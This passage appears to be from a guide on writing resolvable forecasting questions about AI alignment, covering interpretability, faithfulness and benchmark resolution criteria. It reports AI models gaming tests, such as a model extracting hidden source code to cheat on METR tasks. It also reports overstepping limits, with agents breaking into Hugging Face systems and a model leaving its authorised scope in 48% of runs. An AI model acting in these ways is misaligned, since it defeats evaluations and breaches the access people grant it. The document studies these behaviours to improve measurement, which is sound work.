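The simplest test of monosemanticity is to read the text that activates a neuron and judge whether it has a common theme. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) counted a neuron as monosemantic if human raters could attribute 80% of its activations to a single concept. By that rule, a neuron passes if 80% of its activations are on legal terms and the rest are on recipes, even though it responds to two concepts. The result also depends on how broad a concept can be. For example, a neuron that responds to pizza, pasta and wine is monosemantic if "Italian food" counts as one concept.

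Language models have since taken over much of the rating. Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the older, much smaller GPT-2 XL, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated on only 64% of the test phrases that matched their explanations, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them matched the explanations.

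A high score can hide such errors because the original scoring used only ten text samples for each neuron. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on "2000" but whose explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Few random samples contain "2001", so the scoring would rarely reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test to check whether the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They run the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, record the neuron's activity, and copy that value into the first run. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. For most of the tasks they tried, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, and no single neuron changed the model's answer in this way. A rater could therefore judge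 a neuron monosemantic even though it fails the causal test. The results apply to GPT-2 XL, and Huang and colleagues do not extend them to newer architectures.

Much later work replaces neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the model's internal activity. If *x* is the list of numbers describing that activity at one point in a text, the SAE approximates it as

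*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a fixed direction representing one feature, each *z* is how strongly that feature is active, and nearly all the *z* values are zero. Training rewards accurate approximations that use few features. It does not directly reward features for having one meaning, or for being the ones the model uses.

One reason to doubt that SAEs find the model's own features is that repeated training gives different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. The features can also depend on the SAE's size, since a larger SAE may split a punctuation feature into separate ones for commas and full stops.

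Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. The unstable features have little effect individually, and many respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features can still cover the same region of the model's activity in each run, even though each SAE divides that region differently. The answer to whether two SAEs "find the same features" can therefore be no for individual features but yes for the regions they cover.

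Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures can distinguish good features from nearly random ones. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

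Experiments on real language models compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random baselines. One fixed the feature directions at random values, and another fixed the patterns that activate each feature. The third, called soft-frozen, trained the directions but kept them near their random starting points. On an automated interpretability test, where a language model uses a feature's description to predict which passages activate it, the baselines scored up to 0.87 and the ordinary SAEs 0.90. On a causal editing test, which changes one fact about a subject and checks that others stay the same, the baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAEs 0.72.

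The causal result came from the soft-frozen version, whose directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees, so it could still learn something. The fully frozen versions did worse on causal editing, scoring roughly 0.6. Only about 30% of the features with random activation patterns scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs. A question that asks only whether an SAE will score above 0.85 for interpretability could resolve yes for a nearly random one. If the question required a lead of 0.05 over a soft-frozen baseline, the ordinary SAE in their experiment would fail.

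### One set of results, two answers

Suppose someone had asked in January 2026, "Will DeepSeek-R1 be faithful in at least 80% of the cases where a hint changes its answer?" A case would count as faithful if the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a factor, and the question would be resolved using Young's forthcoming data. The question has a named model, a threshold and a public dataset, so it looks ready to publish.

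Young's data contain 1,193 such cases for DeepSeek-R1. The phrase search and panel rate 94.8% of them faithful, about 1,131 cases, so the question resolves yes. Claude Sonnet 4 rates 74.8% faithful, about 892 cases, so it resolves no. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.9 would receive a Brier score of 0.01 under the first judge and 0.81 under the second, although the model's behaviour is the same.

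Asking which of two models is more faithful, instead of setting a threshold, would not necessarily help, because the ranking can depend on the judge. The phrase search and panel rate Qwen3.5-27B as more faithful than OLMo-3.1-32B, by 98.9% to 71.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 rates OLMo higher, by 81.0% to 68.3%. The wording "acknowledges the hint as a factor" is very close to Young's own definition, and both judges' ratings are compatible with it.

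### Four remedies and their costs

The writer could replace the disputed word with a measure of behaviour. For the DeepSeek question, the measure could be how often the chain of thought contains one of Young's 38 patterns. For a question about deception, it could be how often a model gives a wrong answer that it gets right under neutral instructions. Anyone with the transcripts can check the count. But the measure will include some behaviour the claim was not about, such as Gemma's wrong letter followed by a confession, and miss some behaviour the claim was about. Developers could also train a model to repeat the right phrases without making its reasoning any more faithful.

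Naming a published test settles more of the details. The question could specify Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with the prompt Young released. Running that judge on all 10,276 cases cost only $48.99. The criteria need to specify the judge's version and a fallback in case its developer withdraws it. The question will also have the test's faults, so one based on MASK would count the guard as dishonest. Smith and colleagues warn that a deception test designed for one model may need adapting for another, which is a problem for a question about a model that does not exist yet.

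A question writer who does not want to choose one definition can write a separate question for each. For DeepSeek-R1, one question could cover how often the model mentions a hint, and another how often it says its answer depended on the hint. Comparing the results is useful because a model that often mentions hints but seldom presents them as reasons may be giving misleading explanations. Separate questions take more writing and leave fewer forecasters for each, and their answers will not be independent. Someone could still mislead readers by reporting only the favourable answer, so each question should refer to the others.

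Finally, a panel can judge cases that nobody foresaw. Its members might reasonably decide that Gemma was not deceiving anyone, even if the criteria never mentioned confessions. But forecasters must then predict how the panel will interpret "deception", and the members need time to read transcripts. The members may also share a mistaken view of what the model believes. Adding Young's panel of three language models raised the overall rate to 82.6%, well above Claude Sonnet 4's 69.7%, so voting alone does not make a judgement neutral. A human panel would need a written definition and some decided examples too.

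For faithfulness and monosemanticity, a named test is usually the best choice, as long as the question specifies the judge or includes a random baseline. Deception is harder because no existing test establishes what a model believes. A behavioural question with a control condition is safer for deception, and a panel is worth using mainly when the claim is specifically about intent.

### A shared dictionary

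If every writer defines these words separately, forecasters have to learn a new definition for each question. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of the company Parallel created the AI Forecasting Dictionary to avoid this, working with users of Metaculus AI and with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) says the aim was to reuse earlier work so that each additional question takes less effort to write and answer.

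Parallel's *Guidelines* recommend that each dictionary entry contain a definition, examples and non-examples. A writer tags a question with the dictionary's version number so that later changes do not affect it, and marks any word used in a different sense with ^. A tag without a number refers to the latest stable release, and the writer accepts the risk that a definition will change. For terms the dictionary labels as disputed, Parallel advises writers to choose a specific definition or avoid the term.

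The format of Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* suits alignment better than its contents do. It has entries for training compute, self-driving cars and credible media reports, but none for deception, faithfulness or monosemanticity. Its entry on AI safety research describes work to ensure that future artificial general intelligence is safe, but the dictionary doesn't define artificial general intelligence. That entry also lists research on explainable AI as an unclear case. The release dates from 2019, and the guidelines describe it as not yet stable.

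Parallel's *Open Problems* suggests letting a definition take parameters, which would be particularly useful here. For example, HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) would mean high-level machine intelligence that can do 95% of occupations, with up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the cost of a human employee. An entry for faithfulness could work the same way, with the type of hint, the judge and the required standard as parameters. The sentence in which a model reports the professor's suggestion and then says it arrived at B independently would be an example of faithfulness under "mention" but not under "dependence".

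## Writing the resolution criteria, with lessons from disputed AI questions

Shared definitions clarify a question's wording, but the resolution criteria must also specify how to measure the answer. Juan Gil, who studied the problem as an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes three ways a question can go wrong. It can be ambiguous, so that reasonable people disagree about what counts. It can be clear but misaligned, which here means that the criteria do not track what the asker wants to know. It can also be so uncompelling that few people forecast it.

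Gil illustrates ambiguity with a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish consisting mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" covered. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its food away. The two bettors asked an arbiter to decide, who was not certain that the decision was right.

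A misaligned question can also invite manipulation. Polymarket had a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. It settled the market by subtracting his account's total at the start of the week from its total at the end, so deleted tweets lowered the count. During a live stream, someone tipped him a few hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets, and he did. Several traders made over $10,000.

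Tighter wording reduces ambiguity, but Gil points out that it also leaves the resolver less free to follow the spirit of the question. When the criteria don't match that spirit, forecasters who notice will predict the literal criteria, which won't tell the asker what they wanted to know, and forecasters who don't notice may lose despite being right about the substance. According to *Mantic Monday*, traders call someone who loses this way a "rulescuck". Loose wording can lead to disputes, however. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and he then appeared in jackets that some news organisations called suits and others did not. The people voting on the answer switched sides several times before settling on no. Gil thinks some ambiguity can still be worthwhile if the writer expects the criteria to fail to capture the question's intent and trusts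 the arbiter to correct for that.

Parallel, the company behind the AI Forecasting Dictionary, published a more detailed list of faults alongside a database of 76 AI questions. The list has five faults besides ambiguity. The alignment examples in the table are invented.

| Fault | Parallel's example | An example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: the rules omit a possible outcome | Speech recognition beats people in some settings and loses to them in others | A monitor catches more sabotage but raises more false alarms |
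| Spurious resolution: an event fits the words but not the intention | A government nationalises General Motors, which has a self-driving car division, so an "AI lab" is now public property | A model "deceives its developer" by bluffing in a card game |
| Trivial pathway: the answer depends mostly on something irrelevant | Hardly anyone works on the yearly Angry Birds contest for AI players | No laboratory bothers to run the evaluation |
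| Failed parameter tuning: the threshold makes one answer nearly certain | Global spending on AI research stays below $100 trillion | A model cheats at least once in a million attempts |
| Poor incentives: an honest forecast does not earn the best score | A forecaster gives the end of the world 1%, since nobody could collect on a higher number | A forecaster does the same for an AI takeover |

Trivial pathways are the easiest of these to overlook, because the criteria can look flawless. Parallel uses a test from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, under which a good indicator should almost always resolve yes if the important event has happened or nearly happened, and almost never otherwise.

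To avoid these faults, a question writer has to specify the quantity, the version of the test, the threshold, the model's settings, who runs the test, the statistical rule, the fallback source and the conditions for voiding the question. Forecasters have argued over each of these in recent AI questions.

### The quantity

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's time horizon, which differ only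 in how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Ten days earlier, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had given a 96% probability to "The METR time horizon will exceed 20 hours". The rules specify a 50% success rate and METR's page as the source, but don't mention cheating. Sol falls short of 20 hours under METR's standard rule and easily exceeds it under the other two. METR's standard rule is the obvious choice, but a question writer who wants it should name it in the criteria.

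The standard rule also combines what a model can do with whether it cheats, so a later model could get a longer time horizon just by cheating less. A question writer who cares about either should ask about the cheating rate and the time horizon separately. METR warns that the prompts and the wording of the task instructions can affect the cheating rate, so a question about that rate needs to specify both.

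Combining several quantities causes different problems. Metaculus's question on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear requires one system to pass four tests. It must pass the kind of Turing test required for the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots, and score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

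Each test is more concrete than "weakly general AI", but the date of the answer depends on whichever test is passed last, which could be one nobody has a reason to run. The Loebner contest has ended, and a developer that trains its chatbot to admit to being an AI makes it worse at a Turing test without making it less general. The Winograd test could instead be too easy, because a model's training data may include published problems. Even if every test were sound, four independent conditions that are each 90% likely have only a 66% chance of all being true. A writer will usually learn more from a separate question on each condition.

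### The version of the test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Tiers 1–3 form the main set, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. On 11 May 2026, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

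Questions that had already resolved kept their answers, including Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which had resolved no. But at least four sets of rules were still in force for 2026, and they treat the correction differently.

Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* and its counterpart for 80% count only the "original" benchmark, even if Epoch adds tiers or problems. The creator adopted this rule after a trader, Eric Neyman, asked what would happen if Epoch added Tier 4. Neyman suggested using the original problems "modulo small tweaks/corrections", but the creator's reply did not mention corrections. A corrected problem might therefore count as original or as new, and changes to more than two-fifths of the set are too large to fit Neyman's description of "small tweaks".

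Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* has the opposite rule. It switches to an updated version of the benchmark if that version has "comparable difficulty", and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, has the final say. The rule covers updates, but "comparable difficulty" is open to argument. Correcting a wrong answer key makes the set easier to score on, even if the mathematics is just as hard, because correct solutions that were marked wrong now count.

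The rules for Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025) don't specify a version or tier. The market's probability rose from about 23% in mid-May to 83% on 15 June, three days after the correction. Anthropic had also just released Claude Fable 5, so the new version may explain only part of the rise. In Manifold's collection of 2026 questions, FrontierMath thresholds refer to the top score on Epoch's leaderboard, so they apply to whichever version the leaderboard displays.

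Small corrections to a benchmark matter too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded old answers to one and, for the other, re-ran only the models that had scored over 10%. The tier has about 50 problems, so each is worth roughly two percentage points, which is enough to move a score across a threshold.

A writer can reasonably choose either the frozen version of a benchmark or the current one. The frozen version makes scores comparable over time but preserves the benchmark's mistakes, while the current version may measure something different. "Comparable difficulty" is much easier to judge using a model's known score. For instance, the criteria could accept a new version only if a named older model scores within five points of its previous result.

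### The threshold

Errors in a test also limit which thresholds make sense. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems. If all 128 had wrong answer keys, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 172 out of 300, or 57%. The real ceiling may have been higher, because some faults may not have affected the grading. Still, a score above 85% on the uncorrected set might be nearly impossible regardless of mathematical ability. One trader anticipated this when the suspected error rate was only 10%, and proposed a market on the share of solvable problems instead.

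SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, has a similar history. Forecasters in a survey that Epoch AI analysed gave a median prediction of 88% for the best score at the end of 2025, and the actual best score was 80.9%. Epoch doubted that flawed problems had capped the scores, because earlier estimates of the benchmark's error rate were 5–10%.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and stopped supporting the benchmark, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at most 418, or 83.6% of the set, were sound. To score 88%, a model would have had to pass at least 22 of the faulty problems. This was possible because models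 had seen some of the problems in training, and Epoch had found that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model. But the faults now look like a more plausible reason for the shortfall than they did when the question resolved.

The audit came too late to change the survey's answer, but it would matter for any open question with a threshold near 85%, where a yes resolution might be evidence that a model had memorised solutions. Before choosing a threshold, a writer should find out how many items are known to be wrong and what a perfect system would score. The criteria should also cover a result that falls exactly on a threshold. For example, Manifold's Tier 4 market puts 30.0% in the 30–40% range and 40.0% in the next one.

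### The system and its settings

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave the model's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information from the test to the model and returns the model's actions. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

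| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Naming ARC Prize as the source would not have settled a question about whether GPT-6 Astra would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize tests models in two setups. It uses the Standard harness to compare providers under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with features its developer designed for it. It plans to publish both results from now on, so a question writer needs to choose one. The writer should also avoid assuming that maximum effort gives the highest score, since "high" effort did slightly better with the Provider Adapter.

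There was some warning of this in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The writer of a question that opened in June could not have named those harness settings, but could have required whichever set-up ARC Prize used for its main leaderboard on the opening date.

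The criteria also have to specify which systems are eligible. Eligibility was disputed in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market based on a disagreement between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano put the probability of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The market would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

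Christiano's forecast was about an AI "built before the IMO" in one of the years up to 2025. Yudkowsky had objected to an existing challenge's requirement that the system be publicly available before the contest, and stood by a forecast about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Traders later argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. One thought it should if its developer confirmed that it had never been exposed to them. Neyman replied that the system had to exist before the contest. Another trader explained that this condition was there because a later model might have the published answers in its training data.

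Christiano joined the discussion and said he would judge only by how a system built before the 2025 contest performed in it. He expected Yudkowsky to agree. A trader asked why the market ran until December if the contest was in July, and another answered that a company might build a qualifying system before the contest and announce it afterwards. The argument was about three dates that the original forecasts had not separated: when the system had to exist, when it took the test, and how late evidence could arrive. Stating all three in the resolution criteria leaves much less room for dispute.

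### Who runs the test

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. Epoch got 11% from the same model with its own set-up, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a trader asked why an earlier market had already resolved above 30%, and the creator explained that OpenAI's result had counted in that market.

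The trader objected that the figure meant little because OpenAI had tested its model under different conditions from everyone else's. It was like comparing an ordinary exam result with one from a student who had unlimited time and internet access. The creator replied that what matters is what the whole AI system can do, including the software around the model, as long as nobody uses the correct answers to pick the best attempt.

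They were defending different questions. If the claim is that some system can solve these problems, the writer should accept any credible run reported in enough detail to check. If the claim is about progress from one model to the next, a single organisation should run every model in the same way. That organisation's choices will still affect the score. Epoch's current set-up, for example, ends a run at a million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) and forces an answer after 660,000.

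Accepting any reported run has become riskier as harnesses have improved. The software vendor Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the vendor's harness, against an official score of 30.16%. Even if the vendor's figure is correct, a question that counted it would be about the best available software as much as about the model.

### The statistical rule

A test produces many results, and the criteria must specify how to turn them into one answer. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval extends to 40. If the question is whether the model has passed 20 hours, the point estimate gives a no, even though there is a real possibility that the true value is above 20. Most writers will want to use the point estimate because it always gives an answer. A writer who wants strong evidence that a model has passed 20 hours should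 require the lower end of the interval to exceed 20.

Repeated attempts can change a score even more. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and an automatic grader accepts any correct answer from ten independent attempts, the model's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Manifold's Tier 4 market excludes it on the grounds that mathematicians have to submit one answer. The market also requires that the system's computing cost no more than a person's wages for the same work. It needs to specify wages because "human cost" can be measured in other ways. ARC Prize puts the cost of one attempted game at about $12.78 in payments to participants, or less than a tenth of a cent in electricity for their brains.

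Trends require an explicit formula. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses models that set a record on release during the preceding 12 months. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons, and the doubling time is

ln 2 / slope.

The phrase "doubling time in 2026" could mean a figure calculated from the year's first and last models or one from a line fitted to all of them, and the two can differ. Suppose five models appear at three-month intervals, starting at 5 hours and ending at 20. The endpoints alone give two doublings in a year, or 6 months each. If the intermediate values are 9, 12 and 15 hours, the fitted line gives 6.3 months. If they are 5.5, 6 and 6.5 hours, it gives 7.1 months, which falls in a different answer range on Manifold.

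Published figures also change. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's first time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, which METR later revised to about 12. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* allows its creator to resolve a threshold as soon as a model passes it, so the 14-hour threshold could have resolved yes on the first estimate before METR lowered it. Question writers can avoid this by using the figure that stands on a fixed date, or by stating that the first published figure is final.

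### Fallbacks and void rules

Writers often name "credible reporting" as the fallback if the main source fails, as in Polymarket's FrontierMath question. But reporters may omit the details that decide the answer, so even a consensus of reports can be wrong. After Astra's release, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first figure came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

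A better fallback is another way of measuring the same thing. Parallel's database has a question on whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a set of high-school mathematics problems by 2021. It could resolve yes through a credible report, or if a council of experts judged it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried. This covers the possibility that nobody runs the test, but it relies on experts' opinions about an experiment that has not happened. Other sources may refuse to confirm what they know, which affects the choice of resolver.

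One question in the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April, so the question resolved N/A. That was reasonable because the rating no longer existed. However, OpenAI's decision left the forecasts unscored, and people interested in persuasion learned nothing about it from the question.

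If a data source stops publishing, some rules void the question and others resolve it on old data. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* may resolve N/A if METR stops publishing a headline figure and its later tests are too different to compare. The doubling-time market would instead use whatever frontier results already exist. One trader calculated that if METR had stopped after Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would have been 3.7 months. Using old data lets the question resolve, but the answer then depends partly on METR's publishing schedule. Voiding is usually better for an alignment claim, provided the condition is narrow enough that nobody can use it to escape an unwelcome result.

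### A question about staying in scope, repaired

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. These are the company's own figures, and it is unclear from the comparison whether Astra also ran without the safeguards.

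A researcher who wants to test the claim that OpenAI's newer models respect the limits people set, even when the models cannot finish a task, might hastily draft this question: "Will OpenAI's first flagship model of 2027 stay in scope when a task is impossible? Resolves yes if credible reports show that it does." The next table has fixes for every problem in this draft except the definition of a flagship model, which depends on whether the writer ties the question to a date or to a particular model.

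| Choice | Hasty draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Stay in scope" | The share of runs in which the model tries to act on a system outside its authorised targets, whether or not it succeeds |
| Test version | Any | The test OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, or a revision on which GPT-5.6 Sol goes out of scope in 38–58% of runs |
| Threshold | None | Yes at 2% or below, no above 2% |
| Settings | Any | Production safeguards off, with the highest reasoning effort available to customers |
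| Who runs it | Anyone | OpenAI, or an outside evaluator with the same tasks and settings; if both publish a rate, the higher one counts |
| Statistical rule | None | At least 500 runs, excluding those where the model refuses to start; the rate as it stands 60 days after publication |
| Fallback source | "Credible reports" | If the release announcement has no rate, the model's system card, then a signed statement from whoever ran the test |
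| Void rule | None | Void if OpenAI releases no flagship model in 2027, or nobody publishes a qualifying rate by 31 March 2028 |

The threshold is 2% rather than the zero that OpenAI's 0% might suggest. With a threshold of zero, one lapse in thousands of runs would resolve the question as no, and a laboratory could improve its chances by doing fewer runs. With a 2% threshold and 500 independent runs, a model can go out of scope ten times and still pass. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% only about 1% of the time. Runs on near-identical tasks are not fully independent, so the real test would distinguish between these models less reliably.

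The criteria exclude refusals because a model that declined every hard task would never leave its authorised scope, but its results wouldn't show how it behaves under pressure. The range for Sol ensures that the test is comparably difficult. If OpenAI made the test so easy that Sol went out of scope in only 10% of runs, a low rate for the new model would not count.

The void rule has a drawback that better wording can't remove. Forecasters will predict how the model does if a rate is published, and OpenAI may be more willing to publish a good rate than a bad one. Resolving the question as "no" when nobody publishes a rate would discourage silence, but the answer would then depend on the company's communications policy as well as the model's behaviour. Adding a separate question on whether a qualifying rate will be published lets forecasters predict the two separately.

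The repaired criteria can still miss the point in the way Gil describes. A model might stay away from every forbidden system but persuade a person or another AI agent to attack one, and the quantity, read literally, would not include that. The writer could add a clause that lets the resolver count such indirect attempts if the resolver publishes the transcript and the reason. This restores some freedom to follow the spirit of the question, but only for a type of case that forecasters can read about before they answer.

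## Deciding when, and on which model, the question resolves

The repaired question about staying in scope applies to "OpenAI's first flagship model of 2027", which could be a January release that slightly improves on GPT-6 Astra or a far stronger model released in October. A researcher who wants to know whether models keep respecting limits as they become more capable would learn much more from the stronger model, but forecasters can't tell which one they are making predictions about.

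A writer can set a question to resolve on a date, when an event happens, or when a model reaches a level of capability. The examples in the table concern inoculation prompting, a method in which the training instructions openly permit some bad behaviour, such as cheating on coding tests. Researchers hope the model will then not learn to cheat when its instructions don't permit it.

| Fixed by | Example | Left to chance |
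|---|---|---|
| Date | Will any developer report by 31 December 2027 that inoculation prompting halved a model's cheating rate? | How capable the models of 2027 are |
| Event | Will the next paper on inoculation prompting report that it reduces cheating? | Who publishes next, when, and on which model |
| Scale | Will inoculation prompting halve the cheating rate of the first model above a stated level of capability? | When such a model appears, and whether one ever does |

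If a question resolves on a fixed date, everyone knows when the answer will arrive, but the forecast depends partly on the pace of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A forecaster who extrapolated the old rate in April 2024 would have expected a gain of about 16 points over two years, but the actual gain was about 30. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 14-point difference corresponds to almost three doublings. A forecaster who understood a training method perfectly could still have been wrong about how it would perform on the models available two years later.

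Resolving a question on an event such as "the next paper" leaves more to chance. That paper could be a student project on a small model or a developer's report on its flagship model, and a team with a disappointing result might wait until someone else has published. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has objected to this wording in forecasts about interpretability. Naming the team, the kind of model and a final date removes some of the uncertainty.

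A scale-indexed question resolves on the first model that reaches a stated level of compute or capability. Forecasters don't have to guess how fast models will improve, and the answer is direct evidence about claims that a method will keep working on stronger models. But nobody knows when the question will resolve, so it needs a final date in case no such model appears.

### How long a question should run

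Short horizons give forecasters more frequent feedback. Over ten years, a forecaster can learn from 20 rounds of results on six-month questions, but only two on five-year questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting about advanced AI.

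Long-running questions often outlast the things they depend on. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to separate them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Suppose a question depends on a test, a source and a technical term, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of becoming unusable. The chance that all three are still usable is 73% after one year (0.9³), 39% after three years and 21% after five.

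For most claims about a training method, a horizon of six months to two years is a reasonable compromise. This is long enough for a developer to release a new model and short enough for the test to remain useful, but expert ratings collected by McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions are less informative about distant risks.

A long horizon can also distort scores if the question may resolve early. Some platforms multiply a forecaster's Brier score by a participation rate, the fraction of the time the question was open that they had a forecast in place. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that forecasters can then get better scores by misreporting their beliefs. If a 100-day question resolves after ten days, people who had a forecast in place for those ten days count as having participated 100% of the time instead of 10%.

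Consider a question on whether a developer will report sabotage by one of its own models within 100 days. It can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. A forecaster who will take part for just the first ten days thinks a report has a 5% chance of appearing in that period and a 15% chance of appearing later. The honest forecast is therefore 0.20. If the forecaster reports *p*, the expected weighted score is

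0.05(1 − *p*)² + 0.1 × [0.15(1 − *p*)² + 0.80*p*²].

Only an early yes gets full weight, so a forecaster minimizes this score by reporting a *p* of about 0.45, more than twice their honest estimate. Forecasts on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister roughly followed the pattern this incentive would produce, though a single question is weak evidence. A platform can restore the incentive for honesty by measuring participation against the scheduled 100 days, even if the question resolves early.

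### Milestones and questions too distant to resolve

Some claims concern systems that may not exist for decades. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, earlier events that bear on the distant outcome. They suggest planners should revise their assumptions if, for example, AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either could become a forecasting question, although "half of AI research" first needs a unit of measurement, such as hours of work or number of experiments.

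A milestone is most useful when forecasters say in advance how they will respond to it. Let *F* be the claim that inoculation prompting will prevent cheating in models far beyond today's, and *M* the milestone that it works on the next generation. A forecaster might give *M* a probability of 0.6, and *F* a probability of 0.7 if *M* happens and 0.2 if it does not. The forecast for *F* today should then be

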